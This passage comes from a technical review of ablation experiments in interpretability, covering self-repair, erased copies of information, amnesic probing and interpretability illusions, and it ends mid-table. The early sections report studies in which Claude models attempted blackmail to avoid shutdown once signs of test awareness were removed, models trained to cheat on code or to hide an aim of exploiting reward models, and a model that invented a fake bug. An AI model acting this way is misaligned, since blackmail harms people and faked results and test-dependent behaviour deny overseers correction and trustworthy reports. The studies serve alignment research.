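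The finished model can detect injected concepts better than its ordinary answers suggest. Macar and colleagues report that removing a refusal-related direction raised detection by 53 percentage points, with a modest increase in false positives. They also trained a vector to improve the model's reports, and it raised detection by 74.7 points on 100 concepts held out of training, without adding false positives. Training on correct answers can teach a model a new ability to report injections as well as release an existing one, although the vector seemed to use much of the machinery the model already had.

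Ablation can also make a model less likely to report an injected concept. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using the Jacobian lens, which links each direction to a token the model may produce. They zeroed the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best copied these directions from one token position to another, and the model's rate of reporting injected concepts fell from 54% to 9%. Zeroing random heads from the same layers, in five draws, did not lower the rate. These random draws make general damage an unlikely explanation, so the result is good evidence that the reports depend on particular components.

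### Removing the recognition of a test

In the same study, Gurnee and colleagues used ablation to look for behaviour that a model might show only if it did not recognise a test. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional job as an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. While the model read them, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", and also "fake" and "fictional".

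The researchers chose 28 tokens that suggest an artificial situation, including "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "testing". They removed the directions for these tokens from the residual stream at every token position in the middle and later layers, except the last few layers. They then sampled 30 responses from the model to each of six versions of the scenario.

Without the ablation, the model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning in 71% of the 180 runs, and it never attempted blackmail. With the ablation, it mentioned a test in 3% of the runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180, or 7%. In some of these runs, it treated the shutdown as real and concluded that blackmail was its only option. In the large majority of runs with the ablation, it still refused, usually on ethical grounds.

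The model therefore usually said that it recognized the test. The ordinary runs showed no willingness to blackmail, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that awareness of the test had concealed this tendency.

The words "leverage" and "blackmail" in the lens are weak evidence for such a tendency, because anyone who reads about an affair and a threatened shutdown in the same set of emails might think of blackmail without intending to commit it. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the ablation, which was compared only with the unaltered model. Without the usual control of removing random directions, the result could also come from general damage to the model's judgement.

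### Recognising a test and saying so

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, raises a different objection in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of invited responses. Removing a token's direction makes the model less likely to write that token. If a model writes that it is being tested, that sentence can affect what it writes next. Preventing that sentence could therefore change the model's decision even if it still recognised the test.

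Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model did not attempt blackmail even in the roughly 52 runs where its output did not mention a test. After the ablation, there were 13 blackmail attempts in about 175 comparable runs, assuming none of the 13 mentioned a test. If the runs were independent, a split this uneven would arise by chance about 3% of the time. This is modest evidence, especially as the runs came from only six prompts.

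Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests a way to separate recognising something from saying it. They wrote sentences that implied a concept, such as a description of croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Claude to name either the country the sentence described or a country it did not describe. They analysed 63 sentences for which the model did both tasks well.

Removing the direction for the implied concept, France, in later layers made the model less likely to write "France", whether it was told to name the country or avoid naming it. Removing the direction in earlier layers left the model able to name France when asked, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid the word. An equally strong edit to another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. The early representation of France evidently helps the model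 keep "France" out of its answer. This is one of the clearest cases of ablation bringing out something a model had left unsaid, though here the task required the model to leave it unsaid.

The blackmail experiment removed directions at both depths, so it edited both what the model represents early on and what it is about to write. Three further experiments would help separate the possible explanations. Each cell in the table gives the expected effect on the rate of blackmail.

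| Explanation for the 13 attempts | Remove random directions | Ban the 28 tokens only at the output | Remove the 28 directions only in earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the test restrained the model | No increase | Little or no increase | Increase |
| Writing about the test restrained the model | No increase | Increase | Little increase if the model still writes about it |
| The edit damaged the model's judgement | Increase | No increase | Possible increase |

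### A hidden disposition or a different scene?

Even under the first explanation, it is unclear what the 7% measures. The disposition at issue is that the model would sometimes blackmail the executive if it believed the emails were real. Ablation reveals this disposition only if it puts the model in a state similar to that of an unaltered model that believes the emails it is reading are real.

There are reasons to doubt that ablation uncovers states that a model denies or leaves unsaid. The list of tokens included "scenario", "experiment" and "hypoth" (the start of "hypothetical"). A model might use these concepts to think through the consequences of an action as well as to recognise a test, so removing them could make it worse at imagining what would happen after a threat. A model that cannot represent the possibility of a test also differs from one that has considered the possibility and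 rejected it.

Rewriting the scenario would avoid these problems because it changes how the model reads the scene without editing its activations. Gurnee and colleagues tried this with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. They removed signs of artificiality from eleven sets of tests, kept the tasks the same, and measured how strongly the lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over unrelated words. The score fell on all eleven sets, and the fall was statistically significant on eight. The experiment measured signs of test awareness, not changes in behaviour. If a more believable version of the blackmail scenario also produced attempts in about 7% of runs, that result would be much better evidence of a disposition than the ablation alone.

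### Removing what training had added

An experiment on honesty allows a better comparison because the researchers knew how the model behaved before training changed it. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write short ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They tested it without interruptions. In one test, an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and Claude had to write the progress report. In another, Claude's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user. A language model graded the answers from 0, for full disclosure, to 1, for active deception.

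After training, the lens showed more words such as "honestly", "truth" and "transparent" while the model read the tests. The researchers removed the directions for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second, in both the original and the trained model.

| Test | Original model | Original, after ablation | Trained model | Trained, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
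| Hidden order to deceive | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, the ablation restored almost all of the original dishonesty without changing the original model's score, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. In the second test, it made both models more deceptive, by 0.10 and 0.18, so some of the effect may be unrelated to the training.

Nanda's objection applies here too. The trained model improved on the first test mainly by admitting that the bug was invented, and removing words about honesty might make such admissions harder to write. The original model made fewer admissions, so the removal could not reduce them as much. Even so, the trained model returned close to a level of dishonesty that the researchers had measured beforehand, whereas the blackmail experiment had no such baseline.

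### Signs of hidden dispositions without ablation

Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models that other researchers had trained to have hidden dispositions. The first had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it began answering an ordinary request, such as writing a credit-card validator, the lens showed words like "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". The lens showed almost none of these words in a version of the model without that training.

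However, they were already common in a version that had been trained on synthetic documents about ways to cheat but had not yet learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. So the lens may have picked up the topic of those documents as well as any intention to deceive. Later safety training weakened the signal but did not remove it.

The second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score answers during training, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its lens readings even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in those of a comparison model. The plain logit lens showed neither word. In his contribution to Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda calls this result impressive but warns that such narrow training can make a model represent its subject all the time, so the result may not carry over to ordinary models.

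These experiments read the activations without ablating anything, so they show latent information but not whether it controls the model's behaviour. The same is true of the cases from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel and decided to insert a fake one. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan, and "fake" before the model's text mentioned any deception.

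In another experiment without ablation, Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 choose between two outcomes, then made it begin an answer with the one it had rejected. The lens then strongly showed "BUT", yet in 88% of cases the model argued for that option. The "BUT" may be an objection that the model represents but does not voice. To test whether anything suppresses it, a researcher would have to ablate later components and check whether the objection appears when the model has to defend the rejected option, but not when it defends the preferred one.

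## Why can an ablation change nothing even when the information matters?

If a researcher ablates late components in Sonnet 4.5 and the objection behind the "BUT" still does not appear, something may still have been suppressing it. Later components may have made up for the ablated ones (self-repair), or the edit may have left a usable copy of the information in the model.

In the sentence about Maria, self-repair could hide a suppressing head. Suppose a second head follows the late head. In the ordinary run it has no effect on the two pronouns, but when the late head is ablated, it subtracts 2.6 from the lead of "she".

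| Heads ablated | Logit difference | Share of "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 55% |
| Late head | 0.4 | 60% |
| Second head | 0.2 | 55% |
| Both | 3.0 | 95% |

Someone who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters much. Their separate effects add up to 0.2, but removing both raises the difference by 2.8.

### Later layers that compensate

Researchers first noticed self-repair in heads that promote an answer. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 small, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over much of their role. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the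 sum of their separate effects.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, had caused the model to develop backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and compared each layer's direct effect on the top answer's logit with the total effect of ablating that layer. In most layers, ablation did less harm than the direct effect alone would predict, even though ablating a layer can also disrupt later ones.

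The difference arose because a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer after an earlier one was ablated, and because late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two responses with a toy model in which $x$ normally equals the input $u$ and the output is

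$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

If $f = -x$, a later component cancels the signal, so $y$ is zero with or without $x$. If $f$ is normally zero but supplies $u$ whenever $x$ is missing, $y$ always equals $u$. Removing $x$ changes nothing in either case, even though the signal reaches the output only in the second. To reveal a canceled signal, a researcher has to ablate the component that cancels it, as in the exposing test.

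Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended these measurements to single heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the part of the change in the right token's logit that the head's own contribution does not explain:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda expect self-repair to be negative for a head that lowers the logit. Other components would then push the token's logit back down when that head is removed, as the second head does in Maria's sentence.

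Researchers have found self-repair in several model families, but it is incomplete and varies greatly from token to token. Later components may barely compensate for an ablated head on one token and overcompensate on another. A null result on a handful of prompts is therefore weak evidence that the head doesn't matter, and an average over many prompts can hide large effects on some of them.

A single model can compensate for an ablation in more than one way. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 small to the two negative heads, which suppress "Mary" less once the name movers no longer predict it. Backup heads raise the logit of the name they attend to. They attend less to a name that the name movers already predict, so they attend to it more when the name movers are removed. Rushing and Nanda also traced some self-repair to individual MLP neurons. When they ablated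 one late head in Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer often made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. In a smaller model, the neurons that did most of the repair changed from prompt to prompt.

### Dormant backups or standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many "backup" components are already active in the ordinary run, before another component fails. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They then changed the activation of these core neurons in steps and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict.

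For most of these directions, a straight line described the response well:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is the contribution of direction $r$, $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the core neurons, and $\lambda$ is the strength of those neurons' signal. The value of $\lambda$ is 1 in the ordinary run, 0 when the neurons are halfway between their values for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 when they have the opposite version's values. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 had a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 directions counterweights because their contribution rises as the core signal weakens.

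Lines fitted to three settings predicted the responses at two intermediate settings with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. This supports a gradual response, since a backup that responded only after a failure would stay flat and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, however, that another smooth curve might fit equally well. Their main evidence comes from a single task. On the sentences about Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small followed the line, all with negative slopes.

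The backup name movers already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, and their contribution grew steadily as Gong and colleagues removed more name movers. So although they describe the backups as dormant, the two accounts are more similar than they sound.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, self-repair and suppression can be the same mechanism. A component may oppose a signal in proportion to its strength, much like a head that counteracts gender. Ablating the source of the signal then also removes the opposition, which looks like self-repair. Ablating the opposing component instead lets the signal through. The late components that make an ablation look harmless are therefore good candidates to ablate when testing for suppressed information.

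### Rescaling by normalisation

A contribution can also grow without any component responding to the ablation. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Suppose the stream consists of two perpendicular contributions with lengths 3 and 4. Its length is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so dividing by the length gives contributions of 0.6 and 0.8. If an ablation removes the longer one, the stream's length falls to 3 and the remaining contribution becomes 3/3 = 1.0, two thirds larger than before.

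Rushing and Nanda worked out what this does to a logit. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation and nothing else responds, their formula simplifies to

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{S}{S'}\big(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}\big)$$

Suppose a token has a logit of 10, and one head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02, the new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If the ratio is 1.06, the logit rises to 10.07, and the head appears slightly harmful even though it was helping.

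In one late head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the scaling factor fell in 90.66% of cases under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat the figure as a rough guide, partly because they had to limit each token's ratio to between 0 and 100%.

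More recent experiments suggest that rescaling often causes only a small part of the compensation. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to it, but they replaced a neuron's value with another natural one, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed, the effect of the backup name movers still grew about 80% as much as it did without that constraint.

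Rescaling at the last step is less of a problem for logit differences than for single logits. It multiplies the difference by $S/S'$, so it cannot reverse a preference or reduce it to zero. Normalisation earlier in the network can do more than rescale the difference, because it changes the input to later components.

### Deleting one copy of the information

The edit itself can also be at fault. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang gives a minimal example in which an activation stores a property $y$ twice:

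$$h = (y, y) \quad\longrightarrow\quad h' = (0, y)$$

Suppose two coordinates both encode $y$, and a probe uses only the first. Deleting that coordinate makes the probe useless, but a new probe can still read $y$ perfectly from the second. If the model reads $y$ from the second coordinate, its output does not change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model does not use $y$.

Jiang tested whether this happens in trained networks. Jiang trained five types of small network, including transformers and recurrent networks, four times on each of three tasks, for a total of 60 runs. The networks learned to track whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, how deeply a series of brackets was nested, or the result of a series of permutations. After Jiang removed one probe direction, a newly trained probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the runs.

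On the bit and permutation tasks, removing the direction lowered the networks' accuracy by less than 5%, which researchers would usually take as evidence that the networks did not need the information. Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection, which removes many directions. In nine of the ten combinations of network and task, the networks lost between 0.78 and 0.98 of their accuracy above chance. They lost at most 0.039 when Jiang removed random subspaces of the same size.

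The bracket task produced the opposite mismatch. Removing one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by close to a third, yet a refitted probe was as accurate as before. The network depended on the direction that Jiang had deleted, but the information was still there. A large drop in accuracy therefore does not prove that an edit erased the information it targeted.

Jiang repeated the bit task with two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them for it. Erasing up to 256 directions removed 0.71 and 0.89 of their accuracy above chance, while erasing random subspaces removed 0.024 and 0.013. The 0.71 and 0.89 figures are averages over four runs each, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19. The erasure was also incomplete in most runs, since probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 across the bit and bracket tasks.

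One of the small networks gave a more convincing null result. In a single run on the bit task, removing 23 directions left a new probe scoring 0.514, where chance is 0.5, but the network solved the task as well as before. It evidently did not need a linearly readable copy of the information at that layer. It could still have used a nonlinear copy, and no known method rules this out in general. Jiang cites earlier work in which an edit that defeated one kind of nonlinear probe failed against another.

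The choice of direction matters as well as the number of directions removed. In the example with two copies, the difference between the average activations for the two values of $y$ points along $(1, 1)$, and removing that direction deletes both copies. A bias direction built from group averages, like the one in the mortgage study, is therefore safer than a probe's weights, as long as the averages also hold for new prompts.

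Even a complete edit at one layer may not last. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) examined a direction that marked memorised text in Pythia-70M. Removing it at layer 4 reduced the probe's signal there from 0.643 to 0.161, but later layers recomputed the signal from what was left. It had partly recovered by layer 6, and the model continued to recite the text.

### Amnesic probing

Jiang's experiment is a stricter version of amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) to test whether a model uses the information a probe can read. They used iterative nullspace projection to remove grammatical properties from BERT's last layer, measured how well the model still predicted words, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions.

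Elazar and colleagues' clearest null result concerned phrase boundaries in BERT. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Removing this information changed word prediction accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%. Since they continued the removal until probes failed, this is much better evidence that BERT doesn't use the information than a null result from deleting one direction. But it applies only to the last layer, and they suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier. The result also depended on BERT seeing the word it had to predict. When they hid that word, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did.

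Iterative projection can also remove too much. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments and compared the original method with LEACE. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94.1%.

| Property removed | Iterative projection | Same number of random directions | LEACE | Same number of random directions |
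|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For the first two properties, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, this would mean there was no evidence that BERT used either property. But iterative projection had removed 779 and 765 directions, and BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so the random control left almost nothing intact. LEACE needed to remove at most 45 directions and showed that both properties matter, though far less than the drops to 8.7% and 14.6% suggest. A control that destroys the whole activation can therefore make a real effect look like no effect.

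Jiang guards against this by comparing networks after the same number of deletions. On the bracket task, removing 32 probe directions eliminated 0.83 of the transformer's accuracy above chance, compared with 0.04 for 32 random directions. Removing 100 random directions eliminated 0.59.

### Checking a null result

Before interpreting a null result, a researcher should confirm that the edit changed what it was meant to. The probe and the ablation may not act on the same activation. In the Mamba models, the software returns a layer's output separately from the stream it will be added to, so a researcher who stores only the stream gets the activation from one layer too early. Jiang also found that activations in the pretrained Mamba model varied no more between inputs along the probe direction than along a random direction. Removing the probe direction hardly changed the activations, so the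 0.02% drop did not show whether the model used the information.

The next check is to train a new probe on the edited activations, at the same layer and at later ones. If the probe succeeds at the same layer, the edit left a copy of the information. If it fails there but succeeds at a later layer, the model has rebuilt the information or brought it in from another token position. Barez and colleagues note that erasure can also affect other concepts, so the check should also confirm that a probe for an unrelated property still works.

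To check for self-repair, a researcher can freeze later components at their outputs from the ordinary run. Gong and colleagues froze the eight backup heads after removing the name movers, and the right name's lead fell by a further 0.57. Freezing all later components and the normalisation gives the ablated head's direct effect. In Maria's sentence, removing the late head while freezing the second head would show the late head's full effect of 2.8.

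Another remedy is to ablate the main heads and their backups together, but the backups can be hard to find. A backup that does nothing in the ordinary run looks exactly like an irrelevant head until the main heads are gone. Gong and colleagues therefore score each head $u$ by how much its effect grows after the removal of a set $S$:

$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

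where $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change in the logits. With the name movers as $S$, this score separated the known backups from other heads with an accuracy of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the ordinary model reached 0.665. When $S$ was a different set of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so general disruption does not explain its success.

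The method is less reliable when the backups are unknown. Its scores agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. The known backups promote an answer, and Gong and colleagues did not test whether the method also finds backups for suppressing heads.

In the exposing test, a researcher could dampen the first group of candidates, then search the later components again for any that now oppose the group difference more strongly. Adding these to the group and repeating the search would uncover a chain of suppressing heads that single ablations miss. The researcher would need to compare each larger group with random groups of the same size.

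## Can ablation create the effect it seems to reveal?

An ablation can also produce an answer that the intact model was not suppressing. Suppose a researcher sets the gender coordinate in Maria's sentence to zero, and the share of "she" rises from 55% to 95%. The coordinate may have been activating an attention head that suppressed "she". But the ablation could also have caused the rise by activating a neuron that never fires on ordinary text.

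### Activations outside the normal range

Suppose, as before, that the gender coordinate $g$ is about 3 in sentences about men and 5 in sentences about women. Suppose also that an MLP neuron outputs $\max(0,\, 2 - g)$ and adds 1.4 to the lead of "she" for each unit of output. On ordinary text $g$ stays above 2, so the neuron outputs 0. At $g = 0$ it outputs 2, which raises the lead by 2.8, from 0.2 to 3.0. The neuron would add the same 2.8 in Mario's sentence.

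A suppressing head that subtracts 0.56 from the lead of "she" for each unit of $g$ would give the same result for Maria. Removing the coordinate in steps shows the difference:

| Share of the coordinate removed | $g$ | Lead of "she", suppressing head | Lead of "she", silent neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 2 | 1.88 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 1 | 2.44 | 1.60 |
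| 100% | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Even a small dose raises the lead with the suppressing head, whereas the silent neuron has no effect until $g$ falls below 2. Mean ablation, which sets $g$ to 4, also distinguishes the two. A real suppressing component could also have a threshold, so a flat start is a reason to look further but doesn't prove that the effect is an artefact.

Zero ablation is the most likely to create the effect it seems to reveal because zero, unlike a mean or a resampled output, can lie far outside the values a component normally takes. If only zero ablation changes the answer, the cause may be an unnatural state or the loss of the component's constant offset. If zero, mean and resample ablation all give the same result, it is less likely that one replacement caused the effect.

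Agreement is not a guarantee, because values that each occur naturally can be combined in a way that does not. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is 41% further from the centre than the edge of the disc. Resample ablation carries the same risk because it combines a head's output on one prompt with a residual stream from another.

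Grant and colleagues also measured how far three kinds of intervention moved activations from natural ones. One added the average difference between two groups, another replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the third copied a learned subspace from one prompt to another. In all three, the edited activations differed more from the natural ones than the natural ones differed from each other. The comparison did not include zero ablation. A departure from natural activations does not by itself invalidate a result. It is harmless to a claim about the output if it does not affect what later layers compute. It is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, which is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention.

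Their worked example is a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. Adding the average difference between the classes to two class-B inputs turns both into class A. For one input, the only unit active after the change is one that no natural input activates, while for the other, the change comes through a unit that natural class-A inputs also use. The output alone doesn't distinguish these cases. A mean can also be unnatural. The average of the network's two natural class-A activations leaves all three units inactive, so the network does not assign it to class A.

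A researcher can measure how unusual an edited activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, fits a mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to a component's ordinary activations and computes the Mahalanobis distance of an edited activation $a$:

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}$$

The gender coordinate is 3 for half the sentences and 5 for the other half, so its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 1. Ordinary values therefore have a distance of 1, while zero has a distance of 4. The library flags distances above 2 by default. That threshold makes sense for one coordinate but not for a whole activation, because an ordinary activation with 768 normally distributed entries has a distance of about $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$. Comparing the edited activation's distance with those of ordinary activations that were not used in the fit avoids this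 problem.

*reward-lens* classes a flagged activation as harmful if the intervention's effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. This rule cannot separate an artefact from a real release of suppressed information, since both can have large effects. It is better to treat a large distance as a warning, then try smaller doses and other replacements. Grant and colleagues also recommend testing the intervention in other contexts, because an edit that changes nothing on one set of prompts can change the answer on another.

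### Pathways that ordinary inputs leave inactive

Interventions on directions have a further weakness, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call an interpretability illusion. They illustrate it with a network that takes a number $x$ and returns it unchanged:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The third coordinate carries the signal. The first is disconnected: it varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The second is dormant: the output depends on it, but it is always zero. Now take the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the disconnected and dormant coordinates, and copy the activation's coordinate along $v$ from a run with input $x'$. The result is

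$$h' = \left(\tfrac{x + x'}{2},\; \tfrac{x' - x}{2},\; x\right), \qquad y' = 2\cdot\tfrac{x' - x}{2} + x = x'$$

For $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, the edited activation is $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is 5. The edit copies information from the disconnected coordinate into the dormant one, so the direction appears to carry the input even though the unedited network sends the signal only through the third coordinate.

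Directional ablation can go wrong in the same way. Removing $v$ when $x = 1$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$, and the output falls to 0, just as it does when the third coordinate is deleted.

Dropping the third coordinate shows how an ablation could create a bias. Let $h = (x, 0)$ and $y = 2h_2$, with $x = 1$ for one social group and $x = -1$ for the other. The output is 0 for both groups, so the group information is unused. Removing the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

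$$h' = \left(\tfrac{x}{2},\, -\tfrac{x}{2}\right), \qquad y' = -x$$

The outputs for the two groups now differ by 2. Removing $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ instead produces a gap of the same size with the opposite sign. So if the researcher chose the direction because it produced the predicted gap, having predicted which group the bias should favour does not rule out that the ablation created the gap.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They trained directions so that copying the coordinate along any one of them from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order would make the model choose the repeated name. One was in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and another was in the residual stream after that layer. They then repeated the test with only the connected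 part of each direction, the part that can affect later computation.

| What they copied | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers switched to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
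| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and copying the whole activation slightly increased the correct name's lead. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect without its disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so a direction can have a large effect without relying on anything the layer learned.

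### What remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that a network's activations naturally vary in directions that have no effect on later layers, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. In the toy network, the direction $(0, -1, 2)$ also has no effect on the output, since $2 \cdot (-1) + 2 = 0$. The third coordinate carries the signal but overlaps with this direction. By their calculation, removing the disconnected part leaves only 20% of the third coordinate's effect. Copying from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$ then gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction fails the test.

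The 20% figure applies only if the researcher does not rescale the remaining vector to unit length. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct one. If the researcher rescales both remaining vectors, both directions keep their full effect, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. The test therefore cannot separate the two directions in this network with either calculation. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions.

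Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The learned MLP direction switched at most 4.2% of answers, although the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes almost half of the lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

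Neither side disputes the algebra, and part of the disagreement is about how to describe it. In the two-group example, let $a = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (h_1 - h_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The output becomes

$$y = \sqrt{2}\,a - \sqrt{2}\,b = x - x = 0$$

In these coordinates, the network contains a group signal and an equal signal that cancels it, while in the original coordinates the network does not use the group information. Both descriptions give the same output for every activation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this equivalence but find it implausible that real models contain so many cancelling pairs, since their results suggest that such a direction exists in almost every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature.

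A claim of suppression is stronger when the opposing signals come from separate components, such as two attention heads. The architecture sets the boundaries between heads, and a researcher can record what each head contributes in a run without intervention. Opposing signals along two directions within one layer are much weaker evidence, because a researcher can choose the directions so that their effects cancel.

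Makelov and colleagues expected the residual stream to be less prone to the illusion, since all updates at a token position pass through it. Even there, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. For small changes, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of copying all of it, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect.

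Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in the final state of Qwen2.5-0.5B to change the model's judgement of a film review from "great" to "terrible". Copying this one direction moved the logit difference three times as far as replacing the entire input. The training objective kept rewarding larger effects. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, the excess largely disappeared across fourteen models.

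They recommend comparing the effect with that of copying the whole activation at the same location. If the effect is larger than that of the full copy, suppression is still possible, because a suppressed signal would also have a larger effect once separated from whatever opposes it. But the researcher then has to identify the opposing part independently. Choosing the direction without looking at the output also helps. In the two-group example, the difference between the group averages points along the first coordinate, and removing that coordinate leaves the output at zero.

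### When almost any damage gives the expected answer

An ablation can produce the expected result without releasing suppressed information. For example, it can remove a competing answer, shift every answer towards "yes", or damage text that a judge then counts as fair. The broader the definition of success, the more likely arbitrary damage is to meet it.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) is a clear example. Researchers zeroed attention heads in eleven models until the models' accounts of Cinderella, or of how to make a sandwich, resembled the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. They assessed the resemblance with a classifier trained mainly on human transcripts. The classifier had a separate category, "model scrambles", for garbled machine text.

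The researchers then tested whether they could undo these lesions. For each type of aphasia, they computed the difference between a model's average activations on patients' transcripts and on those of healthy speakers. They removed this direction from the residual stream after every layer and counted a lesion as undone if the answer no longer matched the target type. As a control, they removed three random directions, one at a time.

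| Direction removed | Lesions undone in a set of 9 | Lesions undone in the main set of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| The lesion's own direction | 9 | 53 |
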